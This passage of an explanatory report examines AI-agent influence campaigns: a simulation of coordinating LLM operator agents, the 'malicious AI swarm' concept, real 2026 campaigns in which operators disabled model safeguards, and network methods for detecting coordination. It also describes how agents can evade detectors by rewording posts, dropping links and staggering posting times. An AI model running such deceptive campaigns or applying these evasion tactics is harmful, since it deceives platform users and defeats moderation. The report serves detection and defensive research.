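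In the 2025 version, more than 80% of the politically sympathetic agents that adopted the hashtag had done so after seeing only ten of the operators' posts, while opponents needed considerably more. The researchers warn that using a hashtag means joining a discussion, not necessarily agreeing with the campaign.

Real users would also be much harder to reach. In the simulation, one agent in five was an operator, whereas the 34-account network that Luceri's team found in 2024 made up roughly one in 80,000 of the users in the data. The simulated platform also had no moderators and never suspended an account. Orlando and colleagues list both points among their limitations, along with their reliance on one model and one hashtag. They say the results are for comparing the conditions, not for estimating real-world impact. Ballon reports that Luceri also cautioned that it was only a simulation. When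 he spoke of "opinion manipulation and belief change", he was describing a worst case that the study did not test.

### Whether these campaigns are harder to detect

Luceri also predicted that automated campaigns would be much harder to detect. The researchers did not run a detector on their agents, but their figures suggest otherwise. The operators' posts scored between 0.86 and 0.91 for similarity, compared with just over 0.6 for the ordinary agents, and their co-retweet similarity was about three times as high. Better coordination widened both gaps. An investigator looking for accounts that behave unusually alike would have found the ten operators quickly.

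The gap in text similarity may be somewhat exaggerated because the ordinary agents included both supporters and opponents of the campaign, and people who disagree will write less similar posts. A comparison with supporters alone would be fairer. The operators also had no instructions to hide, and agents that tried to vary their posts might succeed.

Outside research supports a narrower version of the prediction. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper about using a simulated Telegram to test detectors, notes that language models make it easy to avoid surface signals, such as many accounts pushing the same content at once to make it trend. It also cites BotSim, a study in which bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated AI botnet. Agents that reword every message will get past software that looks for copied text, and a convincing persona may get past software that judges one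 account at a time. This evidence does not show that agents can escape methods that compare the behaviour of whole groups, the methods Luceri favours.

### The idea of an AI swarm

Two months before Luceri's interview, 22 researchers from several disciplines had set out a similar warning in the journal *Science*. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

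1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and human responses;
4. works with minimal human oversight; and
5. can operate across platforms.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder, the lead author, made a claim very close to Luceri's. He told SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where he works, that AI "can also coordinate the campaign itself".

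The simulated campaign meets only part of the definition. Its agents had personas and memories and ran without supervision, but they used only one platform and adapted to engagement from other agents rather than people. They also varied too little. The swarm Schroeder and colleagues describe is dangerous largely because its members seem independent, with different slang and posting rhythms, and messages to suit each community. Luceri's operators became more alike as they coordinated better. Coordination and variety may conflict, since agents that copy each other's successes will end up sounding the same, and it is unclear how well more capable agents could avoid this.

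The *Science* article is more cautious than Luceri about consequences. It is a policy paper rather than an experiment, and it says the pathways to harm depend on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate. Its main historical example is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the campaign to illustrate the limits of human operators, who lack the resources to test many versions of a message or stay active around the clock. AI could remove those limits, but it might not win the attention of the other 99% of users. In Luceri's simulation, better coordination did not broaden the audience.

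The article gives a good reason for running such simulations. Defenders cannot see how a hostile swarm makes its decisions, so watching simulated swarms may be the best way to prepare detectors for real ones.

### The campaigns reported in September 2026

The New York Times investigation by Frenkel and colleagues provides evidence from real platforms of campaigns that agents ran at every stage. A syndicated version, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes hundreds of agents working on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. In most cases, the operators had turned off their Chinese models' safeguards against this kind of use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that no company can shut down an open model that someone runs on private hardware.

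US officials and researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian campaign worried them most. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. Most AI accounts in such campaigns post a lot and reach almost nobody, so this one is a partial exception, although some of the followers may have been fake and others may not have believed the posts.

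The case with the most public detail is disputed. According to a US security official, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group, used agents to create thousands of accounts that responded to discussions of Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek denied running influence campaigns and, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, called the work defensive research on how people could misuse the Chinese model DeepSeek. He said that the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at raising engagement. If the firm did buy the accounts, the agents did not handle every stage of the work. Posting on both sides is consistent with either an experiment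 or an attempt to inflame the argument.

The investigation supports much of what Luceri said about automation. Operators outside the laboratory gave agents whole campaigns to run with little supervision, and the officials said these campaigns exceeded the speed and scale people could easily achieve. Meta provides some support that does not depend on anonymous officials. In August it reported a "technically significant development" in which AI was part of automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with minimal human intervention. It also identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that had used AI.

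It is less clear whether these agents organised themselves as the simulated ones did. They may have converged by watching each other or followed a plan that their operators built in. People also use AI for strategy while keeping control of the campaign. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists had Anthropic's Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

Investigators found these crude campaigns and traced them to their sources, but these cases don't show how often such campaigns go undetected, because the public hears only about the ones that someone has caught. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can look more like human users, and he expects such campaigns to become more common.

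Such agents may still be unusual. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the American government contractor Two Six Technologies, found that inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, with no major increase, and the company concluded that neither was widely using AI agents to create new accounts. It thinks they were probably using AI to write better posts rather than more of them. The analysis covers one platform and only the accounts the company identified, so it would have missed any agents that blended in as well as Crichton fears.

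## How Luceri would detect campaigns and what he asks of platforms

According to Ballon, Luceri and his team jointly advised platforms in March 2026 to judge accounts more by how they act as a group than by the wording of any single post. The signs they listed include unconnected accounts that share the same material, quickly boost one another or repeat almost the same story. The idea predates their work on AI agents. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues tested it on Twitter in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) and presented the results at the Web Conference in May 2024.

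### Turning shared behaviour into a network

Twitter used to publish the posts of accounts it had suspended for taking part in state-backed campaigns. The researchers took 49 million of these tweets, from about 9,700 accounts in six sets of campaigns. For comparison they used about 159,000 organic accounts that had posted the same hashtags in the same periods. They then looked for five kinds of similarity, which they call behavioural traces:

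- re-sharing the same tweets;
- posting the same links;
- using the same hashtags in the same order;
- re-sharing the same users' posts within seconds;
- writing tweets with similar meanings.

For the first four, they list what each account shared and how often, and give rare items more weight. They then compare the accounts in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two accounts share items in the same proportions and 0 when they have no items in common.

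Suppose three accounts post links to three websites. A posts the first site twice and the second once, so its list is (2, 1, 0). B's list is (2, 2, 0) and C's is (0, 1, 3). To compare two lists, multiply them entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths:

A and B: (2×2 + 1×2 + 0×0) / (√5 × √8) ≈ 0.95

A and C: (2×0 + 1×1 + 0×3) / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.14

B and C: (2×0 + 2×1 + 0×3) / (√8 × √10) ≈ 0.22

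A threshold of 0.8 links only A and B. This example uses raw counts, and the weighting would widen the gap between the scores. All three accounts posted the second site, so sharing it does little to distinguish them. In the simplest version of the weighting, an item that everyone shares has zero weight. A and B would then score 1 with each other, and C would score 0 with both.

Each trace produces its own similarity network. Campaigns favour different tactics, so the share of campaign accounts that appear in each network varies widely:

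| Campaigns from | Same retweets | Same links | Same hashtags | Fast retweets | Similar text | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58% | 77% | 17% | 12% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 94% | 44% | 82% | 71% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 76% | 89% | 70% | 11% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 62% | 61% | 25% | 22% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 59% | 94% | 60% | 34% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 85% | 91% | 38% | 61% | 77% | 96% |

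The last column is for the fused network, which links two accounts if any of the five networks links them. Luceri told Chan in *Detecting Influence Campaigns on X with AI and Network Science* that he uses it because a search for shared retweets alone would do well on Cuba and Venezuela but poorly on Russia.

### What the 42% gain means

Organic users appear in these networks too, so the researchers must separate them from the campaign. Earlier studies kept only the strongest links and treated the accounts that remained connected as coordinated. Luceri and colleagues instead used eigenvector centrality, a measure of an account's position in the network that is high when the account has links to many others that are themselves well connected. A campaign account can score high even if it resembles each of its teammates only slightly, because it resembles many of them. Two friends who retweet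 all the same posts have a strong link but score low because they stay at the edge of the network.

Selecting accounts by their position in a network worked better than keeping the strongest links. It raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that really belong to a campaign, by an average of 42 percentage points (not 42%, as Chan reports). Recall, the share of campaign accounts that the method flags, was similar. The gain applies to the separate networks, not the fused one, and the researchers had tuned both methods using the correct answers, which an investigator facing a new campaign doesn't have.

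They report that the fused network averaged an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign account above a random organic one, so guessing would score 0.5. Fusing did not always help. On the campaigns from Egypt and the UAE, the fused network scored 0.70, while the hashtag network alone scored 0.84.

A second method, which needs labelled examples, gave the best results. It converts each account's place in the fused network into a list of 128 numbers and trains a classifier on these lists. With all the campaigns mixed together, precision was 0.95 and recall 0.70.

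The comparison was probably too easy, though. The researchers had the full history of each campaign account, about 5,100 tweets on average, but at most 100 tweets from each organic account, and about 80 on average. An account with thousands of posts has many more chances to match another account's posts. The researchers acknowledge that differences in activity might separate the two groups for reasons unrelated to campaigning.

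### Genuine users who look coordinated

Fans of a singer, or members of a protest movement, also share the same links and hashtags, often within minutes of each other. Vargas, Emami and Traynor found in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) that legitimate community activity made their classifier less accurate, as did types of campaign that were not in its training data.

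As with the count of AI-generated posts, a low error rate can still produce mostly false flags. Campaign accounts made up nearly 6% of the accounts in the Twitter study. At that rate, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of organic users. If a platform ran the classifier on a million accounts, of which 1,000 belonged to a campaign, it would catch 700 of them and flag about 2,200 genuine users, so three in four flags would be wrong.

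Luceri and colleagues say that wrongly flagging an organic user is the more serious mistake, because the platform may suspend an innocent person. When there are no labelled examples, they recommend a strict cut-off on centrality, like the one the team later used to find the 34-account network, even though this misses more of the campaign. They also present the classifier as one tool among several.

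### Asking a language model

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023) also tried using a language model, Meta's Llama 2, to classify whether tweets from four sets of campaigns belonged to an influence campaign. Without training, it did no better than chance. It classified nearly every tweet as part of a campaign when the prompt included a definition of such campaigns, and almost none when the prompt included two sample tweets. Training on labelled tweets raised the AUC to 0.70, about the same as an older method based on linguistic cues.

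Judging whole accounts worked better. A model trained on the hashtags, links and mentions an account had used reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for one trained on the text of its tweets and 0.68 for the older method. This supports Luceri's general advice, since what accounts shared identified them better than what they wrote. The paper also reports precision and recall figures that are hard to reconcile with the AUCs. It reports that the older method caught 97% of campaign accounts and that 89% of its flags were correct, but a method that accurate could not have an AUC as low as 0.68.

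Combining all the inputs in a single prompt generally made the results worse. *IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, combines text and behaviour differently. It averages numerical representations of the meaning of an account's posts, then feeds that average and the account's number of links in the fused network to a graph neural network, a model that passes information between linked accounts. Unlike the 2023 classifier, it can classify accounts that were not in the network during training. On Twitter campaigns from six countries, it improved on the best earlier methods by up to 20% on a measure that gives campaign and organic accounts equal weight. After training on some campaigns, it could also adapt to another with a few labelled examples.

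### TikTok

Coordinated campaigns are harder to detect on TikTok, because users rarely repost and much of the content is speech and video. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) examined 793,000 videos about the US election that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024.

The researchers identified a group of 68 accounts through their identical strings of hashtags. The account names all began with the same candidate's name. The accounts posted within five minutes of one another, and their videos had the same watermark. Many of the videos were duplicates, sometimes with slightly altered sound. The researchers then turned the audio into spectrograms, which are pictures of sound frequencies over time, and grouped similar ones. More than a third of the videos had synthetic voices, of nine types. These voices were further evidence about accounts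 the researchers had already identified from the hashtags.

In September, another group of 68 accounts put debate footage beside unrelated clips, such as chocolate being made, possibly to hide the duplication from TikTok's software. Some accounts promoting the first candidate had by then shortened and reordered their hashtags, but the timing of their posts still exposed them, which is a practical reason to use several traces.

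Comparing what people said in the videos failed to identify coordination, because thousands of users independently post the same clips of a Trump rally or of Beyoncé at a Harris event, and their transcripts match. Duets and stitches, TikTok's tools for adding to someone else's video, revealed nothing suspicious. Replies produced a cluster of users, but they were committed partisans with no common timing, profiles or scripts. Automatically suspending every cluster would have removed them.

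The study has no confirmed list of campaign accounts to check its results against, so its error rate is unknown. Some of the clusters also had little to do with politics. Accounts in one sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and accounts in another copied stock market videos.

### Campaigns that AI writes

The Twitter campaigns in these tests ran before ChatGPT existed. Luceri's text trace compares the meaning of posts rather than their wording, so using AI to reword every post weakens the trace but may not defeat it. The link trace is unaffected if the accounts still promote the same website, as the 34 accounts in the 2024 election did.

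*TeleTwin* (October 2026) tests this directly. Besides running a simulation, the researchers planted AI-written campaigns among up to 195 real Telegram channels, so they knew which channels were fake. Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most versions, four that pushed the campaign's story.

| Signal | AUC when the campaign is careless | AUC when it adapts |
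|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Shared links | 1.00 (same link) | no better than chance (no link) |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day, vaguer claims) |

Operators can reword posts, drop links and stagger posting times with almost no effort. Shared links therefore remain a way to detect a campaign only when it needs them, for example to send traffic to a website. An operator spreading a rumour can leave them out.

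Similarity of meaning was the most robust signal, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. For quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, even though the AUCs also look respectable. In the hardest version, catching 80% of the campaign meant wrongly flagging 17% of the real channels, including about 30% of those that favour alternative accounts of world politics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector that looked for similar wording instead flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war with Iran. These groups are small, but a platform that acted on such flags could silence one political side more than another without intending to.

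The test did not include Luceri's fused method or a counterpart to his shared-retweet trace. That trace might have helped, because the agents in his team's simulation were detectable largely through their boosting of one another. A campaign could avoid this as well, but it would lose an easy way to make its posts look popular. Group behaviour therefore remains a better guide than single posts for detecting conspicuous campaigns, but less conspicuous ones can escape at least the simpler versions of this approach.

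### What he asks of platforms

Luceri's requests are fairly general. His team wants platforms to act on group behaviour, and to act earlier. In the TikTok study, they found that only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts had disappeared, and they called for more proactive moderation. They also warned that governments or companies could use such detectors to suppress dissent, or mistake real activism for a campaign. But a platform that acts sooner will usually have less evidence, and the team's papers leave it to platforms to decide how much is enough for a suspension.

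Luceri also wants outsiders to be able to hold platforms to account, one of his stated aims for the 2024 election project. He has not tied this to a particular law, and he names no remedy in the abstract of his 2025 essay for computing students.

### Whether platforms have a reason to act

Luceri told Ballon that aggressive bot detection could shrink a platform's active user base, which may discourage companies that profit from keeping people on their pages. This seems to conflict with X's announcement on 27 August 2026 that it had identified a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, calls this X's first public takedown in years.

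The case is a weak test of his point. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, 200,000 accounts hardly affect the total, and the ones outsiders have examined had no audience. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson found at least 59 of them, all with zero engagement. A search for one of their hashtags returned 90 posts, every one from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, so X had probably dealt with these accounts months before it told anyone. Aggressive detection in Luceri's sense would also catch accounts that real people follow and reply to, and X has not shown that it would accept losing them.

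The episode better supports his request about outside monitoring. X didn't name the accounts, so Linvill could check its claim only because the hashtag was visible in X's screenshots and Clemson keeps data from suspended accounts. He may have missed accounts that didn't use the hashtag. Twitter used to give researchers the data. In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it released posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterms. DiResta's team at Stanford and the Atlantic Council found that 84% of the roughly 706,000 tweets had received no likes. When a platform reports only how many fake accounts it found, the public can't tell whether anyone noticed them.

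### Remedies that others favour

Data access for researchers is the proposal closest to Luceri's own work. His Twitter detectors were trained on archives the company released, and the TikTok team could not study reposts partly because TikTok's research interface gave them too little information. He also co-authored *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025), which gives other researchers labelled posts from 26 campaigns. He clearly supports sharing data in practice, but that doesn't mean he endorses a law that would force platforms to do it.

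Luceri does not call for watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, in his USC interviews or his detection studies. Watermarks label single posts, whereas he wants platforms to look at groups of accounts. They would also have missed the recycled Reddit photograph in the 34-account network, and a propagandist who runs an open model on private hardware can leave them out.

He also does not propose limits on paying for fake engagement there, although such limits would directly affect the incentive he describes. If a platform charged advertisers and paid creators only for activity that an independent auditor had confirmed as human, it would lose less by removing bots. Some suspicious accounts in the TikTok study had implausibly large followings that their operators may have bought, which is a reason to look at the market for fake engagement.
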